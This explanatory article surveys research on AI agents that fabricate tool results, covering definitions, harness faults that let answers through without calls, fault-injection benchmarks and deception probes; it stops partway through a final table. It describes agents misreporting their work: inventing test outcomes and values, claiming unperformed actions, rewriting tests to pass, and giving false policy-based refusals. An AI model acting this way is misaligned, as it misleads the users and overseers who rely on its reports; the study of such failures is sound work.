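# How AI agents fabricate tool results, and how fabrication is detected

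## What a tool call is and what counts as a fabricated result

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads what they return. The tools are programs that run commands, query databases or search the web. When the agent finishes, it writes an answer, which the person who set the task usually relies on to learn what happened. Sometimes the answer includes a test result, search finding or account balance that no tool returned, or describes an action that never took place. Researchers call this fabrication, but their definitions vary, and the rates they publish depend on the definition they use.

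Developers who hand a long programming task to an agent rarely follow each step. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's report then often becomes the main account of what changed, for both the developer and any later agent that picks up the work.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a software project's test suite and report the outcome. A test suite is a collection of small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, first sends the model this request and a description of each available tool, which might include one that runs commands. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, a block of instructions that the model reads along with the request.

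The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments, here the command that starts the tests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness runs the command, captures its output and adds it to the text as a tool result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that an identifier ties each result to its call, and that the harness can flag a result as an error. After reading the lengthened text, the model may write another call, perhaps to rerun a single failing test, which repeats the loop. Otherwise it answers, "212 tests passed and 3 failed."

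The company that serves the model runs some tools itself. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers and sends the application a list of the searches and their results. The model's role is the same whether the company or the application runs the tool.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, describes a tool call, its result and the model's answer as parts of one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The model generates tokens until it has written a call, an outside system inserts the tool's output, and the model continues generating. Developers typically train the model to write the calls but not the tool outputs. Still, nothing in the sequence prevents the model from writing text that looks like a tool result. For this reason, LangChain, a software library for building agents, by default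 stops one older type of agent from generating past the label that introduces a result.

The harness, not the model, executes tool calls, so the model's text cannot establish whether the tests ran. The harness can keep an execution trace, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Some harnesses also sign each tool result with a key that the model does not have, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). A trace shows what happened more readily than it shows what supports a given claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes the two because a tool's output can influence an agent's decision without justifying it. A trace may contain a complete and genuine test run that does not support what the agent wrote about it.

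### Four kinds of mismatch

The test-suite agent can go wrong in four relevant ways. In the fourth, the user has also asked it to save the test log in the project folder.

| Case | What the trace or the system contains | What the agent answers |
|---|---|---|
| No call | No test command anywhere in the trace | "All 215 tests passed." |
| Failed call | A test command that timed out and printed nothing | "All 215 tests passed." |
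| Altered result | "212 passed, 3 failed" | "All 215 tests passed", or the right numbers with an invented cause for the failures |
| Action not done | No log file in the project folder | "I have saved the test log." |

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, codes a run as fabricated if the answer asserts values or a successful write when no call ran, or if it claims a write that never succeeded. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucinations" for much the same thing, where an agent claims to have completed stages of a task that it never performed. Under such definitions, even a correct value can be fabricated. For example, an agent that skips the tests and guesses "212 passed, 3 failed" has fabricated a result even if a real run would have printed exactly that.

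When a call fails, the agent can honestly report that it could not obtain the result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) classify responses to a failed call using four yes-or-no questions: whether the response presents a value, whether it warns that the value may be unreliable, whether it declines to give one, and, if it declines, whether the tool result supports the stated reason. In their example, a tool responds to a bank-balance query with a success status and the unreadable string "#Zx!!" in place of the balance. An agent that declines to give a balance because the value is unreadable has made an honest report. An agent that says it cannot access account balances has made what they call an unfaithful refusal, since the tool exists to access them. An agent that passes on the string with a warning has given a hedged answer. An agent fabricates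 a result when it presents a value as the balance without a warning, whether it invents one such as $4,182.30 or repeats the string "#Zx!!".

Sethi and colleagues use these labels to compute two rates over the N trials in which a tool failed. The fabrication rate is F/N, where F counts the fabrications. The "dishonest rate" is (F + U)/N, where U counts the unfaithful refusals. The dishonest rate can never be lower than the fabrication rate, so a reader comparing studies needs to know which rate each study reports. How the tool failed also matters. A timeout that arrives with an error status is a signalled failure. The balance query is an unsignalled failure because it returns a success status with missing or damaged data, so the agent has to notice the problem itself.

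Altered results are harder to define, because the agent did some real work to get them. In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks the formatting and quality of code, but filtered the output down to a summary line with the number of files checked and a note that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary alongside error messages. The agent had run the check, but the output it kept did not establish that the code was clean. Yang and colleagues therefore separate claims that the record contradicts from claims that go further than the record supports, which may still be true. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception in language models, built test episodes around more than a dozen ways of altering a result, including inflating a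 number, inverting a status, dropping a qualifier, naming the wrong source, and reporting only the part of a list that suits the conclusion.

Yang and colleagues use the term "unfaithful reporting" for a broader category than fabrication. They classified 339 claims that agents had conceded after users challenged them. Only 45 misdescribed a recorded measurement, action or check. Another 235 overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often where the edits and passing tests were real. A figure for unfaithful reports therefore should not be read as a count of invented tool results, because most of the reports it includes are milder, or at least different.

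To check whether an agent did what it reported, one compares its report with the state of the system after it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a mismatch between the two false success. For example, an agent tells an airline customer that a refund of $686 has gone through, but the database has no record of it. Checking the final state can expose errors that reading the tool results would miss. In one case from Yang and colleagues' collection, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the work to a code repository and reported "Done." The tests and the push were real, but the agent had pushed to a different repository from the one that held the requested change, so it had not delivered that change.

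The reverse also occurs. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks the rules on the way, in some runs by fabricating communications. Such a run passes a check of the final state.

One run can fit several of these descriptions. An agent that says it saved the log, but never issued the command to save it, has made no call and has also claimed an action it didn't take. The label depends on whether the researchers compared the agent's answer with the trace or with the project folder.

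### What falls outside the term, and what is disputed

A model can write a call to a tool that does not exist, or give a real tool arguments it does not accept. Many authors call this tool hallucination. It is easy to confuse with a fabricated result, but the invented part is the request. The harness can catch most of these errors before anything runs by checking the tool's name against its list and the arguments against the tool's declared format. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) reports a test of ten models on prompts designed to provoke such errors. The models named a non-existent tool 34 times when they wrote calls as free text and 3 times when the interface held them to a fixed format. These checks cannot catch a valid call to the wrong tool, and they do not control what the agent writes afterwards. If the harness rejects a call to a non-existent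 test runner and the agent still reports 215 passing tests, that report counts as a fabricated result following a failed call.

Cheating on tests is also different from fabricating a result. An agent may rewrite a failing test so that it can no longer fail, or add code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. If it then runs the suite and reports that everything passed, its report matches the tool result. This is a serious problem because the tests no longer measure what the user cares about, but comparing the agent's answer with the tool result won't reveal it.

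Studies disagree about whether an answer is fabricated when it faithfully reports a tool result that was itself wrong or incomplete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, grade answers against the true value. In one case, a tool silently returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 "across all rows". They counted this as a fabrication because the true total was $48,750, though they acknowledge that such an answer is grounded in the rows the agent received. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when an agent passes on a corrupted value without a warning. Gurram does not count a comparable case, in which an experimenter secretly changed the city in a weather query and the agent repeated the other city's weather. Gurram classified that run as having wrong parameters and used "fabricated" only for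 answers that were not based on any successful call.

Both views have merit. The user who is given the $32,000 figure is misled whatever the cause, and the agent said it was "across all rows" when nobody had checked that the data was complete. But the agent didn't invent any number, and a program that looks for each stated value in the tool results, or recomputes it from them, would find no error. The answer depends largely on whether the result showed any sign of being cut off. An agent that ignores a notice reading "output truncated" has overstated its evidence, but one that receives a fragment that looks complete may have had no way to tell.

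The harness can also make the record false. *Hearsay* (2026) describes an experiment in which the harness falsified test output so that an agent saw the tests pass. An agent that repeats such a pass is reporting its tool result accurately, and a trace written by the same harness would match the agent's report.

### Fabrication and intent

The studies measure a mismatch between an agent's report and a record. This does not settle whether the model intended to deceive anyone, although the word "fabrication" suggests lying. Deceiving someone ordinarily means saying something you believe is false so that they will believe it. The test-suite agent would have deceived the user only if the model had registered that no tests ran and wrote "all 215 tests passed" to make the user think they had. Comparing the answer with the trace does not establish either condition.

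Several known mechanisms do not require such intent. Kaynar and colleagues describe "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives it and builds on it without noticing anything wrong. Sethi and colleagues call both fabrications and false excuses "dishonest", but they apply the word to the response and did not test what the model had registered. One of their findings is some evidence against concealment. Such responses from their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost disappeared when the tool returned an explicit error, although a model trying to hide failures would have had as much reason to hide those errors.

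An agent's behaviour alone often has more than one possible explanation. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, found agents reporting success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the episode, and the study's measurements could not show which.

A model's later confession is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts an episode in which the model Fable 5 falsely described a program file it had not verified, in the same confident tone it used for its accurate figures. After the user challenged inconsistencies in its account and checked the source documents, the model wrote that it had "made up" what the file did. This admission confirms that the description had no basis, but the model wrote it only after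 the challenge, and a model that had simply guessed wrong could have written the same words.

Better evidence would come from the moment of the false report. The clearest would be reasoning, written before the answer, in which the model notes that the tests never ran and then plans to report a pass. The absence of such reasoning would prove little, since a model may not write out everything that shapes its answer, and the reasoning it does write is often less clear than this. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it acts, tended to rationalise that a task was complete when it could have checked, which looks more like motivated carelessness than a plan.

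Researchers can also use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* uses them to look for deception that a model does not put into words, and its test episodes include false reports of tool results. In those episodes, however, another model wrote the scenario and specified in advance how the result would be corrupted. A probe that detects these scripted falsehoods would still have to be shown to work on those that agents produce unprompted.

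Behaviour that serves concealment can also be evidence of deception. An agent that writes a fake log file to support its claim about a test run that never happened has done more than state a wrong number. It would also suggest deception if false reports became rarer after the user mentioned that someone would read the trace, although the warning might simply make the model check its work more carefully.

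## Agents that report results when no tool ran

Fabrication is easiest to establish when an agent reports a tool result without having called a tool, because the trace will contain no call. Several researchers have counted such answers in benchmark runs and found rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the software around the model and in what each researcher counted.

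### Thirteen models with simulated tools

Gurram tested 13 models on a benchmark with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Each tool is a small Python function that checks its arguments and returns made-up data, such as a weather forecast or the record of a fictional patient. The models all predate 2026, and nine are proprietary and four open-weight.

To find fabrications, Gurram wrote a rule that flags a run if no tool output reached the model but the final answer claims an action or result that only a tool could have supplied. It does not flag empty answers, refusals, bare placeholders or statements of what the agent intends to do. The language model GPT-4.1-mini separately judged every run that contained no tool call.

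| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Share of all runs the rule flagged | Runs without a call that the judge called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% | 97 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% | 131 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% | 46 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% | 29 |
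| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% | 24 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0% | 0 |

The rule-based rates are lower bounds, because the rule rarely flags a run wrongly but misses many fabrications. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's flags, but the rule caught only 66.3% of the runs the judge called fabricated, or 73.0% if answers containing only placeholders are excluded. Across the whole table, the judge found 437 fabrications and the rule found 331. GPT-4o judged the same runs and agreed closely with GPT-4.1-mini. However, two language models can make the same mistake, and Gurram treats the judges' figures as provisional until people have labelled the runs.

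In the table, models that skipped tools more often generally fabricated more often, but they differed in how often they fabricated a result after skipping. The judge found nearly the same number of fabrications for GPT-4o-mini (29) and GPT-4.1-mini (28). GPT-4o-mini made no tool call in 120 runs, so it did not fabricate a result in most of them. GPT-4.1-mini rarely went without a call, but when it did, it almost always reported a result anyway.

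These runs come from the experiment in which Gurram secretly changed an argument, such as the city in a weather query, in each agent's first tool call. The tampering should not have inflated the counts much, since a run without a tool call has no argument to change. Gurram also scored untampered traces from the same benchmark, using a stricter check against the simulator, and found fabrication in 51% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's runs, the same share as with tampering.

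Fabrication of this kind can also make a model look good. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gemini-2.0-Flash appeared to "reject" 95% of the corrupted arguments, but it had made almost no calls that an experimenter could corrupt.

### How the harness lets the answer through

Gurram's harness used ReAct, an older format that runs the agent loop in plain text. The model names a tool on a line labelled "Action", the harness adds the tool result on a line labelled "Observation", and the model ends the loop by writing "Final Answer".

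Two features of this harness let the model give an answer before any tool had run. Gurram had set no stop sequence, a string of text at which the software cuts off the model's output, so the model could keep writing after it had named a tool. And if the parser, the code that picks instructions out of the model's text, found a final answer, it ended the run without executing the action above it. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs without a call, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The answer then reported the model's prediction of what the tool would return.

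In nearly all of these runs, the model had requested the tool and the harness dropped the request, so the rates are hard to interpret as a measure of the models alone. The choice of model still matters, because GPT-4o made a tool call in all 50 of its runs in the same harness.

The same fault has appeared in CrewAI, a library developers use to build agents. In the bug report *Agent does not actually invoke tools, only simulates tool usage*, redvelvets describes an agent that was supposed to research AI in healthcare with a web search tool. The model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B, wrote three search requests. After each one it wrote its own "Observation" summarizing five search findings, and it finished with a report based on them. The search program never started, and the monitoring software recorded no tool activity. According to redvelvets, the problem also occurred with GPT-4.

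qizwiz (2025), in *Fix Issue #3154*, traced the fault to CrewAI's parser, which returned as soon as it found "Final Answer:" and did not check for an action in the same text. This contributor had previously written more than 500 lines of code to look for changed files after a tool ran, which could not work because the program never reached the tool. The new proposal was nine lines long and raised an error whenever a response contained both an action and a final answer. An automated code reviewer then found that another part of CrewAI would catch the error and return the invented text as the final answer anyway. It also warned that the check could reject a legitimate call whose input happened to contain the words "Final Answer:".

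A stop sequence, like LangChain's default stop at "Observation:", is the more common remedy, but developers may have to switch it off for models that do not support stop sequences. The stop can also fail on models that do support them. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that Mixtral stopped correctly at the label while LLaMA3 models wrote past it, probably because they tokenize the text differently. The researchers had to change the label to "Response" for some models and override LangChain's standard function. A stop at "Observation:" also does not help if the model goes straight from the action to a final answer. In that case, the harness has to refuse the answer until the action has run.

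Native function calling avoids much of this. The model writes its request in a dedicated format, and the harness receives the request separately from any answer to the user. Gurram found that Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in the ReAct harness and 93.5% under native function calling. Gurram does not give a fabrication rate for native function calling, but at most 6.5% of those runs could have contained a fabrication without a call. In the ReAct harness, the rule flagged 17% of runs.

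Gurram ran a small pilot to test whether models fabricate more when their tools are simulated. Four OpenAI models each did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones (web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and a file reader). The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real tools, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 changed the most, from 23.8% to 15.0%. In 33 pairs of runs, only one run contained a fabrication. In 23 of these pairs, the runs diverged before any tool executed, when the model decided whether to make a call. The differences within pairs therefore look more like ordinary variation between runs than a reaction to the tools.

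The pilot is better evidence for the effect of switching tools than for the level of fabrication, because it counted any confident answer without a successful tool call as fabrication. Its tasks included question answering and reasoning, where a model may answer from memory without claiming to have used a tool.

### A skipped tool is not always a claimed one

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models with native function calling on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 required a tool, and 250 were control questions that the model should have answered directly. For the tool tasks, Soni chose return values that contradict what a model would probably guess. In one example, the tool returns a share price of $247.83, while the model's training data suggests about $180. An answer near $180 therefore shows that the model did not use the tool's value,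 even though nobody can see where the number came from.

Soni gave each tool task one label by a vote between a fixed rule and two language-model judges. A "Tool-Skip" has no executed tool call. An "Output-Fabrication" has a call, but the answer adds structured details the tool did not return. A "Result-Ignore" also has a call, but the answer does not reflect what the tool returned. The rates below are shares of the tool tasks.

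| Model | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.53% | 5.11% | 1.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Across all 19 models, Tool-Skip rates ran from 11.80% to 28.53% and Output-Fabrication rates from 0.13% to 2.42%, or roughly one to 18 tasks per model. Output-Fabrication by definition excludes every answer given without a call, which is the kind Gurram counted, so its range is not the overall rate of fabricated tool results. It also excludes cases where the model called the tool and then reported a different number, which Soni labels Result-Ignore, and answers that were merely empty or generic.

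The Tool-Skip rate, by contrast, overcounts fabrication, because the label covers responses that need not involve a false claim about a tool. A model gets the label if it refuses, asks which company the user means, gives a price from memory without saying where it got it, or writes a tool call as plain text that the harness never executes.

Soni excluded two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, from the main comparison because they executed no tool calls on the tool tasks. In several cases they still gave plausible values in answers that began with "Per" and a tool's name. The benchmark's finance instructions include an example answer that opens the same way, with "Per `get_quote`". A model that copies this format without making the call will attribute its guess to a tool, even if it has no tendency to do so elsewhere. The harness may also have failed to recognise some of mistral-7b's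 calls.

An agent that calls tools readily may still report inaccurately. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the control questions, which needed none, but failed to use the returned value on nearly a third of the tool tasks.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used real services instead of prepared answers. Its 1,000 tasks draw on 220 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The instructions never name a tool, so the agent has to choose the right ones from a list that includes irrelevant ones. When an agent failed a task, an automated diagnosis assigned a main cause, one of which was "No Tool Use". The paper reports this cause as a share of failures, so multiplying it by each model's failure rate gives an approximate share of all runs.

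| Model | Tasks passed | "No Tool Use" among failures | Approximate share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 40.1% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 25.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 9.1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The stronger models rarely failed in this way, although the decline was not steady. GPT-5.5 made no tool call in 13.0% of its failures, up from 3.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 scored close to 75% overall, so these failures made up about 3% of all its runs, which is still more than for GPT-5.4. The share of failures with no tool call also rose from 4.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

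Bandi and colleagues found that the newest models more often went wrong after gathering their evidence. Faulty synthesis, in which the agent combined its tool results incorrectly, caused 19.8% of GPT-5.5's failures and 25.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The published categories do not show what an agent told the user when it made no tool call. An o3 Pro run with no call could have ended in an invented search result, an answer from memory or an apology.

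### Agents with no tools to call

A tool can also be missing altogether, for instance because a connection dropped or a developer made a configuration mistake. Two studies from 2026 removed the tools on purpose.

In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three models for plans to insert genes into a human genome. Each of the 40 plans required six quantities that only specialised software could compute, such as a safety score for the insertion site. Without tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 98.8% of the 240 quantities, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model 100%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 97.1%. These are the highest rates in any of the studies, but the prompt required the models to fill in all six fields, so a model that followed its instructions had little choice but to make up numbers. It did not have to claim that a tool had produced them.

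When Ali and colleagues told the models not to invent values, Haiku and Nemotron invented none and the small Qwen model invented 5 of 240. A model with zero cases in 240 could still have a true fabrication rate as high as about 1.6%, so they argue that an instruction offers no guarantee. When tools were available, none of the models invented anything, even though the small model obtained only 27% of the quantities through a tool call.

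Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.5 in October 2026. Their agent helps engineers choose settings for a type of metal 3D printing by calling software that predicts defects and spatter, the droplets that fly off the molten metal. They kept the agent's usual instructions, which required it to use tools for every quantitative answer, but gave it an empty tool list. The model did not mention the missing tools in any of the 725 runs. In 80.4% of the runs, it wrote a fake tool call as text. Most of those runs ended there, leaving the user with useless code. In 17.5% of all runs, the model also wrote a fake result and reported it, in one case a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval.

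When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani replaced the usual instructions with a single sentence describing the assistant's role, the fake calls disappeared. The model still answered 90% of the 505 requests for predictions with numbers, verdicts or recommended settings, without mentioning that it had no prediction software. But only 5% of responses presented these as the output of a model or database. The fabrication rate under that prompt is therefore 90% if any unsupported answer counts, or 5% if the agent must also name a false source for it.

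Telling the model to state when it had no tool helped less here than in the genome study. It did so in 80% of its answers, but usually gave estimates anyway. Another 16% of its answers were substantive and didn't mention that it had no tool.

An agent can also state that it has no tool results but leave this out of its conclusion. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, defines a failure in which the model writes that it cannot call its tools, assumes what they would have returned, and then treats the assumption as evidence. In the study's example, the model assumes that a log shows "connection refused", and the final answer presents this as something it observed, so someone who reads only the diagnosis would not see that it was an assumption.

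With its tools restored, Claude Opus 4.5 reported their results accurately. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani compared the spatter values in 385 runs and the defect types in 344 with what the tools had returned, and every one matched. The exception was the permitted range for laser settings, which the tool did not return. If an engineer asked for a setting outside that range, the tool adjusted the setting and returned only the new value. In 8 of 50 such runs, the agent made up a range. After the developers added the range to the tool's output, the agent stated it correctly in all 50.

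### Comparing the rates

Suppose a user asks for a share price and the agent writes "$180" without calling its price tool. Ali and colleagues would count this as a fabrication because no tool call produced the number. Gurram's rule would probably flag it too, since a current price has to come from a tool. Soni would record a Tool-Skip, which does not count toward the benchmark's fabrication rate. Bandi and colleagues' analysis would include the run only if the agent failed the task. If the agent had written that it could not look up prices, Soni would still record a Tool-Skip, but Gurram's rule would treat the answer as a refusal and not flag it.

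The studies also use different denominators. Gurram reports a share of all runs, Bandi and colleagues a share of failures, and Ali and colleagues a share of individual numbers, with six numbers in each plan. None of these cases involved a tool that ran and failed. Sethi and colleagues studied that situation, which has separate rates. *StateMirror* (2026) uses a similar term for a different problem. It reports "hallucinated tool calls" in 43.9% of 4,398 coding runs, but the agents in those runs did call their tools. The term refers to calls based on wrong assumptions about the files and software the agent is working with.

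The most useful comparisons for developers therefore keep the model fixed and change its setup, as with Qwen2.5-14B under two interfaces or Claude Opus 4.5 with and without its tools. Both suggest that developers could prevent much of this fabrication with a harness that runs every requested call and makes clear to the model when it has no tools.

It is less clear how often the leading models of late 2026 report results when no tool ran, because none of these studies includes a model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families. The closest available figures are for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and they count all runs without a tool call, whether or not the agent then reported a result.

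## Experiments that make tools fail

Traces from ordinary runs record what agents told users after a tool failed, but they are poor evidence of why agents invent results. Hard tasks produce more failed calls and also more wrong answers, so an auditor who finds invented values after failed calls cannot be sure that the failures caused them.

In fault injection, researchers make a tool fail in a way they chose in advance and watch what the agent does. The harness intercepts a tool call and returns that failure to the model. Researchers can repeat the task with the same model and prompt, change only what the tool returns, and attribute a consistent difference in the answers to that change. They also know the correct value, or know that the agent had no way to get it.

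A difference between runs with and without a fault has to be consistent, because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task left the system in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Anyone who ran each task once with a fault and once without would mistake some of this variation for an effect of the fault.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with a broken calculator. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

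### A success status and no usable value

In September 2026, Sethi and colleagues published an experiment in which the agent could not get the answer. Their 1,024 items cover 16 fictional company systems, such as banking and flight records, and eight types of failure. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. The harness forces the model to call the tool and returns the same unusable result on every retry, so the experiment measures only what the agent tells the user.

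They sorted the answers into honest reports, unfaithful refusals, hedged answers and fabrications, as in the earlier example of the unreadable bank balance. Their dishonest rate counts both fabrications and unfaithful refusals.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its system prompt resembled one a company might give a deployed agent, and included an instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Under this prompt, 14.10% of its answers on 688 items were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues excluded the other 336 items from this figure because the request was for something the tool did not claim to provide, so a refusal might have been truthful.

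| Failure | Status returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | Success | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | Success | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired value | Success | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | Success | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | Success | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | Success | 8.1% | 3.5% |
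| Server error | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Each percentage is based on 86 answers, so one answer changes it by 1.2 points. The gap between signalled and unsignalled failures is still large. The model almost always reported the failure when there was an error status.

The status cannot be the whole explanation, however. Empty and redacted results both arrived with a success status, but the redacted ones led to dishonest answers more than five times as often. A redacted or corrupted result puts something where the balance belongs, and the model can repeat it. Sethi and colleagues did not test the same content under both statuses, so their results do not separate the effect of the status from the effect of having something to repeat.

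The published fabrication rates, including the 45.3%, count both invented values and placeholders presented as answers, such as "The balance is [REDACTED]." A user would probably see that something was wrong with the placeholder, but not with an invented balance. Only one of 5,111 answers across the experiments was hedged.

The prompt's wording also affected the dishonest rate, which fell to 10.17% with a neutral prompt that omitted the instruction to rely on the tool's value. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated more when the prompt contained the instruction, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. With a stricter version of the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 12.06%, so the added emphasis did not increase fabrication. The problem was probably that the model was instructed to answer from the tool result but not what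 to do if the result contained no answer. Consistent with this, the rate dropped to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues had the model state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded.

Sethi and colleagues also tried the system prompts that come with three software libraries for building agents. The dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures are not directly comparable with the 14.10%, because they come from a simpler procedure, in which the model answered once after a replayed tool call, and include items outside the tool's scope. They also read the prompts of nine such libraries and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

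### Invented reasons for refusing

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely blamed a failure on a rule or limit that did not exist. These unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74% of its answers under any of the untreated prompts tested on the 688 items. The paper also identified one factor that makes them more common.

Singh gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models 30 routine office requests, and replaced the tool results with empty, null, malformed or incomplete data under a success status. With a neutral system prompt, one answer in 396 (0.25%) blamed the failure on an invented policy or limit. When Singh added a line telling the model to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted or confidential information, 15 answers in 380 (3.95%) did so. One agent, asked for a patient's allergy history, replied that it could not access medical records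 "due to privacy and security protocols". Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical-record tool, and none involved tools for stock levels or transactions.

The agent's privacy explanation was false, because it had already called the tool and received nothing. The added line did tell it to protect confidential information, and it may have judged that a patient's allergies qualified, but that was not why it had no answer. An operator who reads the explanation will think a privacy rule is working when a database is broken.

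An automated judge can easily miscount these refusals. Sethi and colleagues had a person check ten answers that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had labelled unfaithful refusals on items outside the tool's scope. The person rejected all ten labels because the agents had truthfully said that the tool did not provide the value.

Singh also reports that 56.6% of answers under the neutral prompt were fabrications, a much higher rate than others in this area. The figure depends on a strict reading of "no data". Singh counted an agent as fabricating if it said no profile data was available for a user, but as honest if it said it was "unable to retrieve the profile". In some of these cases the tool had returned an empty list with a success status, which in ordinary software means that no records match. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when an agent reads missing data as zero or "none",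 yet they found a rate of only 8.1% for empty results. The judges in the two studies probably differed in how they distinguished "no data came back" from "no data exists", and the studies also tested different models.

### Real files and partial data

The tools in both experiments were stubs, small programs that return a prepared response. In November 2026, Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The minimum number of tool calls needed for each of their 30 tasks ranged from two to seven. Every task had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it, so an agent that noticed a fault could often work around it.

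The researchers used nine types of fault. Some failures were real, with the operating system refusing to open a file because the researchers had removed the agent's permission to read it. In other cases, the harness produced the error or damaged the result. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, and the other faults persisted.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one and graded it as correct, an honest failure, or fabricated. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. The four agents each completed 525 runs with a fault, for a total of 2,100.

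| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

The type of fault made an even larger difference:

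| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
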